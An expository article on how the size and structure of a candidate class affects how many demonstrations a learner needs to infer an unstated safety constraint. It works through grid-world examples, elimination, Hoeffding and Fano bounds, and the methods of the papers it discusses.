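# How the Size of a Candidate Class Affects the Data Needed to Identify a Constraint

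## What does it mean to identify a constraint, and how is a candidate class measured?

Constraint inference is the problem of working out an unstated rule by watching someone who obeys it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) introduces the subject with the example of a household robot that may have to learn from recordings of people cooking that plates must not break. The robot starts with a set of possible rules, called the candidate class, and the recordings eliminate some of them. The sample complexity of the problem is the amount of data the learner needs to reach a stated accuracy and confidence. It depends partly on how many candidates there are and how varied they are.

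The field took its present shape between 2018 and 2021. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, inferred forbidden regions from a robot's safe paths. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked possible constraints by how probable each would make the recorded behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on their method and gave the task the name most papers now use. The set-up has changed little since. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, still start with an expert who performs a task about as well as the rules allow, a reward the learner knows, and a constraint it has to learn.

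### Nine cells and one expert

In a small example, an agent moves around a grid of nine cells, with A, B and C along the top, D, E and F across the middle, and G, H and I along the bottom. It moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, and loses one point per step, so the best route is the shortest one. The learner knows all of this and knows that some cells may be off limits, but not which ones.

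An expert has to get from D to F. The direct route through E takes two steps, but the expert goes through A, B and C, which takes four.

If any combination of cells could be forbidden, there are $2^9 = 512$ candidates. The expert stood on five cells, so every candidate that forbids one of those five is wrong, and 16 remain, one for each way of permitting or forbidding E, G, H and I. The expert would have taken the shortcut through E if it were permitted, so the eight candidates that permit E are wrong too. The remaining eight all forbid E and differ only in which cells of the bottom row they forbid. The route along the bottom also takes four steps, so the expert's choice of the top route doesn't show whether the bottom cells are permitted. If the expert later walks straight along the bottom from G to I, the only candidate left is the one that forbids only E.

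The version space is the set of candidates that the data have not yet contradicted. Here it shrank from 512 to 16 to 8 to 1.

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states (the cells), actions (the moves), probabilities for where each action leads, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the cost. The expert follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

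$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between zero and one, makes later steps count for less. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the expert went through.

If costs are never negative, setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives a hard constraint, meaning the expert never does anything that carries a cost. A positive $\epsilon$ gives a soft constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint permits even very costly states as long as the chance of reaching them is small enough. Suppose E costs 1 and the limit is 0.1. Without discounting, the best policy crosses E in one run out of ten. A single recording of the expert crossing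 E would refute the hard constraint but would be unsurprising under the soft one, so identifying a soft constraint takes repeated observations even in a world this small.

### Too strict or too loose

A demonstration can rule out a candidate in two ways. The candidate is too strict if it forbids something the expert did, and too loose if it permits a trajectory with higher reward than the expert's on the same task.

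A visited cell is definitely permitted, but a shortcut that the expert ignored shows only that at least one cell along it is off limits. If the shortcut crosses $k$ cells of unknown status, it rules out only the case where all $k$ are permitted, which is one combination in $2^k$. The shortcut through E crossed one unknown cell and therefore halved the version space; a shortcut across ten would have removed about a thousandth of it. Chou and colleagues address this by looking for better trajectories that change only a short segment of the demonstration, so that few cells could explain why the expert avoided them.

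Their own worked example shows how much the ignored shortcuts add. It is a five-by-five grid with diagonal moves and a U-shaped forbidden region, and the class contains every possible set of forbidden cells, $2^{25}$ or about 33.5 million candidates. These are the numbers left after each demonstration:

| Evidence used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
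| Visited cells and ignored shorter paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The learner cannot distinguish the last three candidates, whatever task the expert performs. Two cells remain in doubt, and any shorter path that goes through one also goes through the other. The learner can tell that at least one of the two is off limits, which leaves three possibilities: only the first is, only the second is, or both are.

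Evidence that a candidate is too loose rests on two assumptions. One is that the learner knows the reward. A learner who didn't know it couldn't rule out that the expert on the nine-cell grid simply likes the top row. Many pairings of a reward with a constraint explain the same behaviour, so methods in this field generally take the reward as given (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) likewise distinguishes constraint inference, which holds the reward fixed and looks for the constraint, from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for an unknown reward in an unconstrained setting.

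The other assumption is that the expert is good at the task. Chou and colleagues allow an expert whose cost is up to $1+\delta$ times the best achievable, so an alternative counts as certainly unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. On the nine-cell grid, the expert took four steps and the shortcut takes two, so the inference about E holds as long as the expert always takes fewer than twice as many steps as necessary. For human drivers in a simulator, they treated alternatives below 90 per cent of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability that an alternative was unsafe to zero as its cost rose from 90 to 100 per cent.

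Scobee and Sastry instead assume a noisy expert who picks each permitted trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This changes which candidates are tied. If the top and bottom routes were both open, such an expert would take them equally often, and the chance of seeing only the top route in ten recordings would be below one in a thousand. The unused bottom row therefore gradually becomes evidence of a constraint, whereas an expert with a fixed habit could always take the top route without revealing whether the bottom one was open. It is not always clear which kind of expert a paper assumes. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) treats an equally rewarding path that the expert never takes as a violation in its informal sketch, but the formal definition that follows requires strictly more reward.

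### Choosing the candidate class

So far every set of cells was a candidate. Suppose the learner had instead assumed that at most one cell is off limits. That class has only ten members, and the learner needs one fewer demonstration because the trip from D to F is enough to identify the constraint. The visited cells rule out five candidates, and the shortcut rules out all the others except E.

The saving depends on realisability, the assumption that the true constraint is in the class. MIT's lecture notes *Learnability and VC Dimension* start from this assumption and relax it later, and most results on constraint inference make it in some form. If E and H are both off limits, the true constraint is not among the learner's ten candidates. The expert can still go from D to F over the top, so the learner settles on "E only", and nothing in that route shows the Error. If the expert then has to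 get from G to I and takes six steps to go all the way round, "E only" is shown to be too loose, because it would have allowed a two-step route. No candidate is left, so the version space is empty.

A candidate class can also be too large. Scobee and Sastry point out that if every set of state-action pairs is a candidate, the most likely constraint is always the most restrictive one, which forbids everything the expert was not observed doing. On the nine-cell grid, that means forbidding E, G, H and I after one demonstration. Their test environment, a nine-by-nine grid with eight moves, has up to 648 state-action pairs and so around $10^{195}$ candidates of this kind. They instead used fewer than a hundred building blocks, each forbidding a single state, action or feature of the environment.

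### Three things "learning the constraint" can mean

Papers in this area pursue different goals under similar names, and the amount of data they need differs accordingly.

The most demanding goal is exact recovery, where the version space shrinks to the true constraint. Kim and colleagues call it a "red herring" on realistic problems, because two constraints may differ only in states that the expert never visits, and there is no natural way to break the tie. A common response, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the data. After the trip from D to F, this preference selects "E only" from the eight surviving candidates. That choice may well be right, but it depends on the preference for small constraints, because the data would look the same if H were off limits too.

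Yue and colleagues try to recover the whole set of constraints that fit, which they call the feasible cost set, rather than a single one. It contains every cost function under which the expert's policy is optimal and which marks no more state-action pairs as extra costly than needed to explain the policy. If we ignore the second condition, the corresponding set on the nine-cell grid after one demonstration is the eight survivors. Identification in this sense means finding the group of constraints that the learner cannot tell apart from the available data.

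A learner can also aim to act safely without identifying the true constraint. On the small grid, it could keep to the cells that the expert has used. It would then do as well as the expert when going from D to F. To go from G to I, assuming the start and goal are permitted, it would need six steps where two might be enough, because no demonstration shows that H is open. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, apply a similar idea to whole policies. Their learner doesn't know the experts' rewards, so it cannot infer constraints from the shortcuts they didn't take, and it allows itself only behaviour equivalent to a mixture of the demonstrated policies. They prove that these mixtures form the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

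The benchmark by Liu and colleagues scores a method by how often the resulting policy violates the true constraint and how much reward it collects before any violation. A learner that wrongly forbids the entire bottom row still gets a perfect score on the trip from D to F. These scores are therefore good evidence about whether a policy acts safely on the tasks tested, but considerably weaker evidence that the method has recovered the constraint.

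### Measures of size

The simplest measure of a candidate class is the number of candidates, $N$, but its logarithm is often more useful. If each piece of evidence halves the number of remaining candidates, $\log_2 N$ pieces are enough to identify the right one. That means nine yes-or-no answers for 512 candidates and twenty-five for 33.5 million. Many bounds depend on the logarithm of $N$, including the one Kim and colleagues prove for the number of tasks.

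Counting candidates doesn't work when the class is infinite, as it is when the edge of a forbidden region can lie anywhere. We can instead count parameters, the numbers needed to specify a candidate. An upright rectangle in the plane has four, and a neural network may have millions. The number of parameters also limits the number of candidates a computer can represent. If it stores each of $d$ parameters in $b$ bits, the class has at most $2^{bd}$ members, and the logarithm of its size is at most $bd$.

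The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures what a class can express rather than how it is written down. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the forbidden region is a single interval on a line, two points can be labelled in all four ways: some interval contains neither point, some only the left, some only the right, and some both. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

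For a corridor of 100 cells the measures compare as follows:

| What may be off limits | Candidates | $\log_2$ | Parameters | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of cells | $2^{100}$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One unbroken stretch, or nothing | 5,051 | 12.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything from some cell onward, or nothing | 101 | 6.7 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the same corridor into 1,000 cells raises the number of stretches to 500,501 and its base-2 logarithm to 18.9, while the VC dimension stays at 2. The VC dimension of a finite class never exceeds $\log_2 N$, but in general a class's VC dimension can be much larger than its number of parameters. For example, thresholds on a sine wave have one parameter, the frequency, and an infinite VC dimension. The classical theory assumes examples of both labels. A learner who sees only permitted behaviour needs a measure based on intersection closure, which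 is the class enlarged to include all intersections of its permitted sets.

None of these numbers measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart. The eight survivors on the nine-cell grid have a base-2 logarithm of 3 whichever trips the expert makes. If the expert only goes from D to F over the top, all eight will remain, but one trip from G to I leaves only one. Separation measures this difference. It is the smallest probability, across all wrong candidates, that one demonstration contradicts the candidate, and it is zero when every demonstration is that trip from D to F.

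### What counts as a sample

The unit used to count data matters. In the same example, eight candidates remain after a thousand recordings of one task, but only one remains after two recordings of different tasks. Scobee and Sastry count trajectories, with 100 in their grid-world illustration. Kim and colleagues count tasks, each with its own reward and expert policy, and set aside how many trajectories are needed to determine each policy. Lindner and colleagues count both the demonstrated policies and the trajectories recorded from each.

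Yue and colleagues measure data in environment samples. Each sample is one observed step of the learner's own exploration, which the learner needs because it does not know in advance where actions lead. If the learner can ask the expert questions, the unit is a question. In the nine-cell grid, after the first trip from D to F, three questions, one each about G, H and I, would be enough to identify the constraint.

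A method that needs little data of one kind can need a lot of another. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which often uses a modest set of demonstrations but extensive trial and error in the environment, some of which violates the constraint the learner is trying to identify. Methods from inverse optimal control, the older engineering approach to the same problem, typically need few demonstrations and no exploration, but they assume the learner already knows the equations of motion and the general form of the constraint.

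## How many demonstrations pick one constraint from a finite list?

Suppose a learner has a list of $N$ candidate constraints, exactly one of them true, and watches an expert carry out tasks drawn at random. Let the separation $p$ be the smallest chance, across the wrong candidates, that one demonstration contradicts the candidate. If the learner accepts a probability $\delta$ of failing, we can calculate a number of demonstrations that is always enough from $N$, $p$ and $\delta$.

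Take one wrong candidate. A demonstration leaves it standing with probability at most $1-p$. If the demonstrations are independent, all $m$ of them leave it standing with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, and because $1-p \le e^{-p}$, that is at most $e^{-pm}$. There are $N-1$ wrong candidates, and the chance that at least one survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. This last step is the union bound, and it gives

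$$\Pr[\text{some wrong candidate survives}] \le (N-1)\,e^{-pm} \le N e^{-pm}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ as soon as

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{p}.$$

The learner never rules out the true constraint, because the expert obeys it and does the task well. Once the learner has ruled out every wrong candidate, it has identified the true constraint.

On the nine-cell grid, suppose the expert goes from D to F on nine tasks out of ten and from G to I on the tenth. The trip from D to F leaves seven wrong candidates, which only the trip from G to I rules out, so $p = 0.1$. With 512 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 93 demonstrations. The learner needs only 29, because it has to see each trip just once, and after 29 demonstrations the chance of having missed either trip is below 5 per cent. The union bound is too high here because it adds the seven candidates' separate chances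 of not being ruled out, although a single trip along the bottom row rules out all seven at once.

In practice the learner rarely knows $p$, which depends on the true constraint and the mix of tasks, but it can choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ instead. After $\ln(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a new demonstration would contradict each remaining candidate with probability at most $\epsilon$. Some of these candidates may be wrong unless $p$ is larger than $\epsilon$. If $p$ is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough to rule out every wrong candidate.

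If the list is short, one can also skip the bound and directly count the candidates that fit the demonstrations. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) does this for in-context learning, where a model must learn a concept from examples in its prompt. The method lists every admissible concept, treats descriptions with identical behaviour as one, and finds the shortest run of examples that leaves only one concept. This is done before judging the model, because a wrong answer is poor evidence of bad learning if the examples fitted several concepts.

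### What a longer list costs

For $\delta = 0.05$, the elimination bound gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Separation $p$ | 1,000 candidates | 1 million | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 34 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 169 | 307 |
| 0.01 | 991 | 1,682 | 3,063 |

A list a billion times longer requires about three times as many demonstrations, while a separation between candidates ten times smaller requires ten times as many. But lengthening the list often also reduces the separation, because new candidates tend to resemble the old ones.

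In one example, a shelf has 100 compartments, and the expert may use all those to the left of a boundary and none to the right. The boundary can be in 101 places. Each task puts a reward in one compartment at random, and the expert takes it if the constraint permits and leaves it otherwise. If a candidate's boundary is one place off, only a reward in the compartment between that boundary and the true one can contradict it, so $p = 1/100$ and the bound is 762 demonstrations.

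If the same shelf is divided into 1,000 narrower compartments, there are 1,001 candidates, $p$ falls to $1/1000$, and the bound rises to 9,905, thirteen times its previous value. The logarithm raises the bound by 30 per cent, and the separation raises it by a factor of ten. If the 900 extra candidates had all been easy to rule out, so that $p$ stayed at $1/100$, the bound would have been 991.

Even that 30 per cent comes from the crudeness of the union bound, which treats every wrong candidate as if it were as hard to eliminate as the hardest. A boundary $j$ places off meets a contradiction with probability $j/100$, so the distant ones disappear quickly. Adding up the actual chances on both sides of a boundary somewhere inside the shelf gives

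$$\Pr[\text{some wrong candidate survives}] \le 2\sum_{j\ge 1} e^{-jm/100} = \frac{2}{e^{m/100}-1}.$$

This is below 0.05 after 372 demonstrations, or after 3,714 with the narrower compartments. The formula no longer contains $N$. On this shelf, a longer list requires more demonstrations only because it places more candidates close to the true constraint.

All of these counts assume independent demonstrations. Consecutive steps within a recording are not independent, so a learner that counts every step as a sample will overestimate its evidence. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which deals with robots that invent the symbolic conditions they plan with, has a version of the bound for this situation. After $K$ episodes of $n$ steps each, the probability that the learned model misses more than a share $\epsilon$ of what is feasible is at most

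$$N\left(e^{-Km\epsilon} + K(m-1)\,\beta(k)\right), \qquad m = \lfloor n/k \rfloor .$$

Here $m$ counts only one step in every $k$, and $\beta(k)$ measures how strongly steps $k$ apart still depend on each other. The number of candidates multiplies both terms, and more episodes do not shrink the second. The spacing $k$ must therefore be wide enough to bring $\beta(k)$ well below $\delta/N$. If the dependence fades exponentially with distance, the spacing must grow with $\ln N$, and the number of recorded steps then grows roughly with $(\ln N)^2$, which is still slow but faster than the simple logarithm suggests.

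### When one demonstration cannot refute a candidate

Under a soft constraint, or with an expert who makes mistakes, a single recording may refute nothing. The learner can instead score each candidate on every demonstration and compare the averages. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average over $K$ independent demonstrations is off by $\epsilon$ or more:

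$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{average} - \text{expected score}| \ge \epsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2K\epsilon^2}.$$

The union bound multiplies this by $N$. Setting the result to $\delta$ and solving for $K$ gives

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 530 demonstrations for 1,000 candidates and 876 for a million.

Accurate averages identify the true constraint only if its expected score beats every other by more than $2\epsilon$. The gap in expected scores therefore replaces the separation, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the inverse square of that gap. With the same 1,000 candidates, a learner needs 52,984 demonstrations at a tolerance of 0.01, a hundred times as many as at 0.1. If a single observation can refute a candidate, that observation takes about $1/p$ demonstrations to appear. A small shift in an average takes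 more data to distinguish from chance, because chance fluctuations shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

Kim and colleagues prove a bound of this second kind for constraint inference. To score a candidate $c$ on a task $\tau$, they find the policy $\pi^\tau$ that earns the most reward while satisfying $c$, and compare its total cost under $c$ with that of the expert's policy $\pi_E^\tau$. The quantity to estimate is the average over random tasks,

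$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau, c) - J(\pi_E^\tau, c)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost over the $T$ steps of a task. Their Lemma 3.3 states that

$$K \ge O\!\left(\log\!\left(\frac{N}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

tasks are enough to estimate $V(c)$ within $\epsilon$ for all $N$ candidates at once. The proof is the one above, with $2T$ as the width of the range of scores.

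The factor $(2T)^2$ is large for a task of a thousand steps mostly because of the units. Costs add up over the task, so a fixed tolerance for error in the total becomes stricter as the task gets longer. If we rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, we get the same 530 and 876 as before, now counted in tasks. A tolerance of 0.1 is then rather loose, since over 1,000 steps it allows an error of 200 in a total that can vary by 2,000.

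### What the guarantee covers

In Theorem 3.5, Kim and colleagues turn these estimates into a statement about behaviour. Their learner first discards every candidate that any of the observed experts violates. It then alternates between two steps: it finds the best policy for each task under the current candidate, and it picks a new candidate that penalises those policies as heavily as possible relative to the experts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the candidates it passes through leads to policies that, averaged over new random tasks,

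- exceed the experts' true cost by at most $\bar\epsilon T + 3\epsilon T$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the error left over from stopping the alternation early;
- fall short of the experts' reward by at most $2\epsilon T$.

With enough tasks, every candidate that passes the first filter permits the expert's policy on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new tasks. On those tasks, the best permitted policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. On the rest, it earns at most $2T$ less, because the reward at each step lies between $-1$ and 1. The average loss in reward is therefore at most $2\epsilon T$. The bound on cost has the same $2\epsilon T$ plus another $\epsilon T$ for errors in estimating $V$.

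Kim and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the filter too, which requires $1/\epsilon^2$ tasks. With the elimination bound, that step would need only $\ln(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ tasks, because a candidate passes only if none of the observed experts violates it. The total would stay the same, since estimating $V$ still takes $1/\epsilon^2$ tasks.

The theorem does not guarantee that the learner recovers the constraint. Two candidates may have the same $V$, or lead to equally good policies on common tasks, and the learner can choose either. For exact recovery, Kim and colleagues require a much stronger condition: as many suitably different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a serious violation on a rare task is still possible.

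The count of tasks also leaves out the recordings needed to measure each expert's expected cost, because the paper ignores "all finite-sample issues". This omission matters little for estimating $V$, because one recording per task gives an unbiased estimate of the expert's cost and averaging over tasks reduces the noise. It matters more for the filter, which has to check every expert against every candidate. With a hard constraint, one visit to a forbidden state is enough to show a violation. With soft constraints, applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 530 tasks and 1,000 candidates at a tolerance of 0.1 gives 844 recordings per task, or about 447,000 in total. This is a worst-case figure, and a better analysis would probably lower it.

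Lemma 3.3 also applies only to finite classes, while the alternating procedure assumes a convex class, meaning that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. A convex class with more than one member is infinite. Kim and colleagues say the extension to infinite classes is easy and cite work that would supply it, but they don't carry it out.

### A lower bound from information

The results so far show how many demonstrations are enough. To see whether the number must grow with $\log N$, we can treat the true constraint as a message that the demonstrations carry to the learner. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If each demonstration carries at most $b$ bits about which candidate is true, the learner needs at least roughly $(\log_2 N)/b$ demonstrations.

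Fano's inequality makes this exact. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for a message drawn uniformly from $N$ possibilities. With information measured in bits, it reads

$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer}] \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N},$$

where $I$ is the information that the learner's answer carries about the message. The answer cannot carry more than the data do, and independent demonstrations together carry at most the sum of what each carries alone. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the learner therefore needs

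$$m \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 N - 1}{b}.$$

Suppose only one task in a hundred tests a point on which the candidates disagree, and each such task yields a single yes-or-no answer. Then $b$ is at most 0.01, and with 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, any method needs at least 847 demonstrations. If each of those answers contradicts any given wrong candidate half the time, the separation is 0.005 and the elimination bound is 1,981. The number of demonstrations needed lies between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of about two and a half.

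A demonstration can carry far more than one bit. On the nine-cell grid, the first trip from D to F provided six bits by cutting 512 candidates to eight, and the walk from G to I provided the other three. A long recording that passes through many cells on which the candidates disagree may provide as much information as dozens of yes-or-no answers, so even a very large class may need few demonstrations. The lower bound on the number of demonstrations therefore depends as much on the tasks as on the size of the list.

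The inequality also applies to any subset of the list. Scarlett and Cevher describe the usual proof strategy as a search for a hard subset, with many members that the data barely distinguish but that still require different answers. They say choosing such a subset is often considered "somewhat of an art". A thousand nearly identical constraints can give a higher lower bound than a million very different ones, because $b$ is much smaller for the nearly identical constraints.

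### Acting well without identifying the rule

A learner may only need to behave acceptably. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this goal in a setting close to constraint inference. A question can have many acceptable answers, and an unknown rule from a list of $N$ determines which answers are acceptable. Each demonstration shows one acceptable answer to one question. The learner has to give acceptable answers to new questions, and it gets no feedback on its answers.

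Maximum likelihood, which picks the explanation that makes the recorded answers most probable, can fail with just two candidate rules. Suppose one rule accepts only the answer 0 to every question, the other accepts both 0 and 1, and the first is true. Every demonstration shows a 0, which both rules permit. A learner that maximises likelihood over all ways of answering acceptably under either rule will copy the recorded answers on questions it has seen, but on a new question it may follow the looser rule and answer 1. If most questions are new, it can be wrong almost all the time, however many demonstrations it has had.

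The separation in the elimination bound is zero because a demonstrator who may choose freely among acceptable answers never contradicts the looser rule. A learner of constraints can use ignored shortcuts as evidence, but Joshi and colleagues' learner cannot, because the demonstrator gains nothing by preferring one acceptable answer to another.

Joshi and colleagues prove, again with two rules, that maximum likelihood can still fail even if the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks uniformly among the acceptable answers. For instance, suppose there is one question with twenty possible answers. One rule accepts answers 1 to 10, and the true rule accepts answer 1 and answers 11 to 20. The demonstrator always gives answer 1. Under the uniform assumption, that answer has probability 1/10 if the first rule holds and 1/11 if the true rule holds, so the first rule makes the recordings more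 likely. A learner that adopts the first rule and answers uniformly is right one time in ten, whereas repeating answer 1 would be right every time.

Scobee and Sastry's method is open to the same error because it assumes an even choice among equally good options. An expert's fixed habit could make a constraint that permits fewer trajectories look more likely than the true one. Maximum likelihood is sound if the list of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's actual policy. Joshi and colleagues show that with $N$ candidate policies, an optimal demonstrator among them, and $m$ demonstrations, the shortfall of maximum likelihood is at most $6\ln(2N/\delta)/m$. But a single rule is compatible with a huge number of policies for choosing among acceptable answers, so $N$ can be huge even when the list of rules is short.

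A majority vote among the remaining rules learns eventually, but slowly. In ordinary yes-or-no prediction, each wrong majority vote eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Here, rules that accept the wrong answer may also accept the demonstrated one, in which case they are not eliminated. Joshi and colleagues prove that the vote makes at most $N-1$ mistakes on a list of $N$ rules, and they construct lists on which it makes about $N/2$.

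Their solution changes the weights of the votes. Every rule starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. Once it has seen the demonstrated answer, it does the following:

1. It sets the weight to zero for rules that reject the demonstrated answer.
2. It doubles the weight of rules that accept the demonstrated answer but reject the learner's own.
3. It leaves the remaining weights alone.

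Because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, the second step adds no more weight than the first removes, and the total never rises above its starting value of $N$. Each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, so after $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$. It cannot exceed $N$, so $M \le \log_2 N$. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though it never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

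For randomly drawn questions, this leads to a requirement of order $(\log N + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ demonstrations for an error rate of $\epsilon$, provided the demonstrator is always right. The constants are larger than in the elimination bound. With natural logarithms, the theorem gives 1,548 demonstrations for 1,000 rules and 2,654 for a million, at an error rate of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$. These counts understate how hard the method is to run, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule.

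Chakraborty and Ma (2026) show in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations must grow with the logarithm of the list size $N$. They construct a list of rules that differ on about $\log_2 N$ rare questions, where the correct answer to each question is independent of the others. A learner can only guess on the questions it has not seen, and it needs on the order of $\log N/\epsilon$ demonstrations to see enough of them. Other lists can require fewer demonstrations, and if one answer is acceptable under every rule, the learner needs none, however long the list.

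With imperfect demonstrators, the number of demonstrations needed rises to order $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof uses a form of Fano's inequality. Each question comes with two possible answers and a random mark for every rule, showing which answer that rule accepts. The demonstrator gives the answer the true rule accepts only slightly more than half the time. For example, there might be a million rules, a demonstrator who is right 52 per cent of the time, and a learner who has to be right at least 51 per cent of the time. Each demonstration then carries at most 0.0023 bits about which rule is true.

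The learner can succeed without extracting all 20 bits, because one policy can reach 51 per cent under several rules at once. Chakraborty and Ma prove that no policy can do so under more than 2,500 rules, so the learner only has to narrow a million rules to 2,500, which takes 8.6 bits. At a failure probability of $1/64$, their argument gives a minimum of 3,253 demonstrations, compared with 8,067 from the ordinary Fano inequality for identifying the rule itself.

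A learner that may give two answers, and gets credit when either is acceptable, can give both every time. It is then always right without any demonstrations, but it knows nothing about which rule is true. Chakraborty and Ma prove that, for any list, allowing two or more answers reduces the number of demonstrations needed back to order $1/\epsilon$, even when the demonstrator is poor.

For the same reason, a guarantee that the learner will give acceptable answers is much weaker than a guarantee that it will identify the rule. Joshi and colleagues' weights are spread across the rules that might be true, and a heavy weight is no sign that a rule is the right one. In the example with answers 0 and 1, a learner that always says 0 is correct under both rules, and it cannot learn from further demonstrations whether 1 is acceptable. That doesn't matter as long as 0 remains available. But if a later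 task rules out 0, or requires the learner to judge someone else's answer of 1, the learner needs to know which rule is true, and its record of acceptable answers doesn't help.

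## What changes when several candidate constraints can hold at once?

Each list considered so far contained complete rules, exactly one of which was true. But a learner often has to build the rule from parts, such as a ban on one cell, one move or anything green. With $k$ of these elementary candidates, any combination of which can hold, there are $2^k$ possible sets. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) count 92 elementary candidates on a nine-by-nine grid (81 cells, eight moves and three colour labels), which makes about $5 \times 10^{27}$ sets.

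For $2^k$ sets, the logarithm in the elimination bound is about $0.69k$, so the bound on the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to $k$. Far fewer are usually enough, because a demonstration that contradicts one elementary candidate also contradicts every set containing it. The learner therefore has to eliminate at most $k$ candidates rather than $2^k$ sets. Demonstrations never contradict true elementary candidates, so these remain after the false ones are eliminated.

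### Building a set by maximum likelihood

Scobee and Sastry start from a nominal model, which describes the task without the unknown constraints. The nominal model can be generic. For example, a model of a car might include speeds up to 500 km/h, and the learner infers that drivers on one road stay below 100 km/h. The nominal model can also describe the same place at an earlier time, in which case the inferred constraints are changes, such as a new obstacle.

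Under their noisy expert, a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ permitted by } C} e^{R(\xi')},$$

if the constraint set $C$ permits it, and zero otherwise. The normalising sum $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For $N$ independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of the $N$ probabilities.

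The rewards of the recorded trajectories are fixed, so $C$ can affect this product in only two ways. If $C$ forbids any recorded trajectory, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise it depends only on $Z(C)$, and a smaller sum means a higher likelihood. Suppose a new candidate would block a share $q$ of the probability that the current model gives to all trajectories. Adding it multiplies $Z$ by $1-q$, and therefore multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by

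$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^N}.$$

This is greater than one whenever $q$ is greater than zero, so any candidate that the demonstrations don't contradict raises the likelihood, provided it blocks something the expert might have done. With ten demonstrations, a candidate that blocks a quarter of the probability makes the demonstrations almost 18 times more likely, whether or not the constraint is real. If the class is unrestricted, the most likely set of constraints therefore forbids everything the expert was not seen doing.

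Finding the best combination of a given number of constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets that together cover as much as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best answer. Scobee and Sastry use a greedy search instead. At each step, the algorithm computes the share of trajectories that would violate each remaining candidate, counting each trajectory at most once per candidate. It then adds the candidate with the largest share among those that no demonstration violates, updates the model and repeats.

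After two steps, the greedy choice blocks at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair would block. After three steps, it blocks at least 70 per cent of what the best three would block, and the figure is at least 63 per cent for any number of steps. This doesn't guarantee that the chosen constraints are true, because a set of false constraints can also block a lot of probability.

The nine-cell grid shows both the method's strength and its bias. Suppose the learner considers only trajectories of up to four steps and has one recording, of the expert going from D to F over the top. The uncontradicted candidates are E, G, H and I. In the nominal model, trajectories through E have 89 per cent of the probability, so the algorithm adds E first. Two trajectories are left, one along the top and one along the bottom, each with probability one half. Forbidding any one of G, H or I blocks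 the bottom route, so the algorithm adds one of them. It leaves out the other two because forbidding them would block nothing further.

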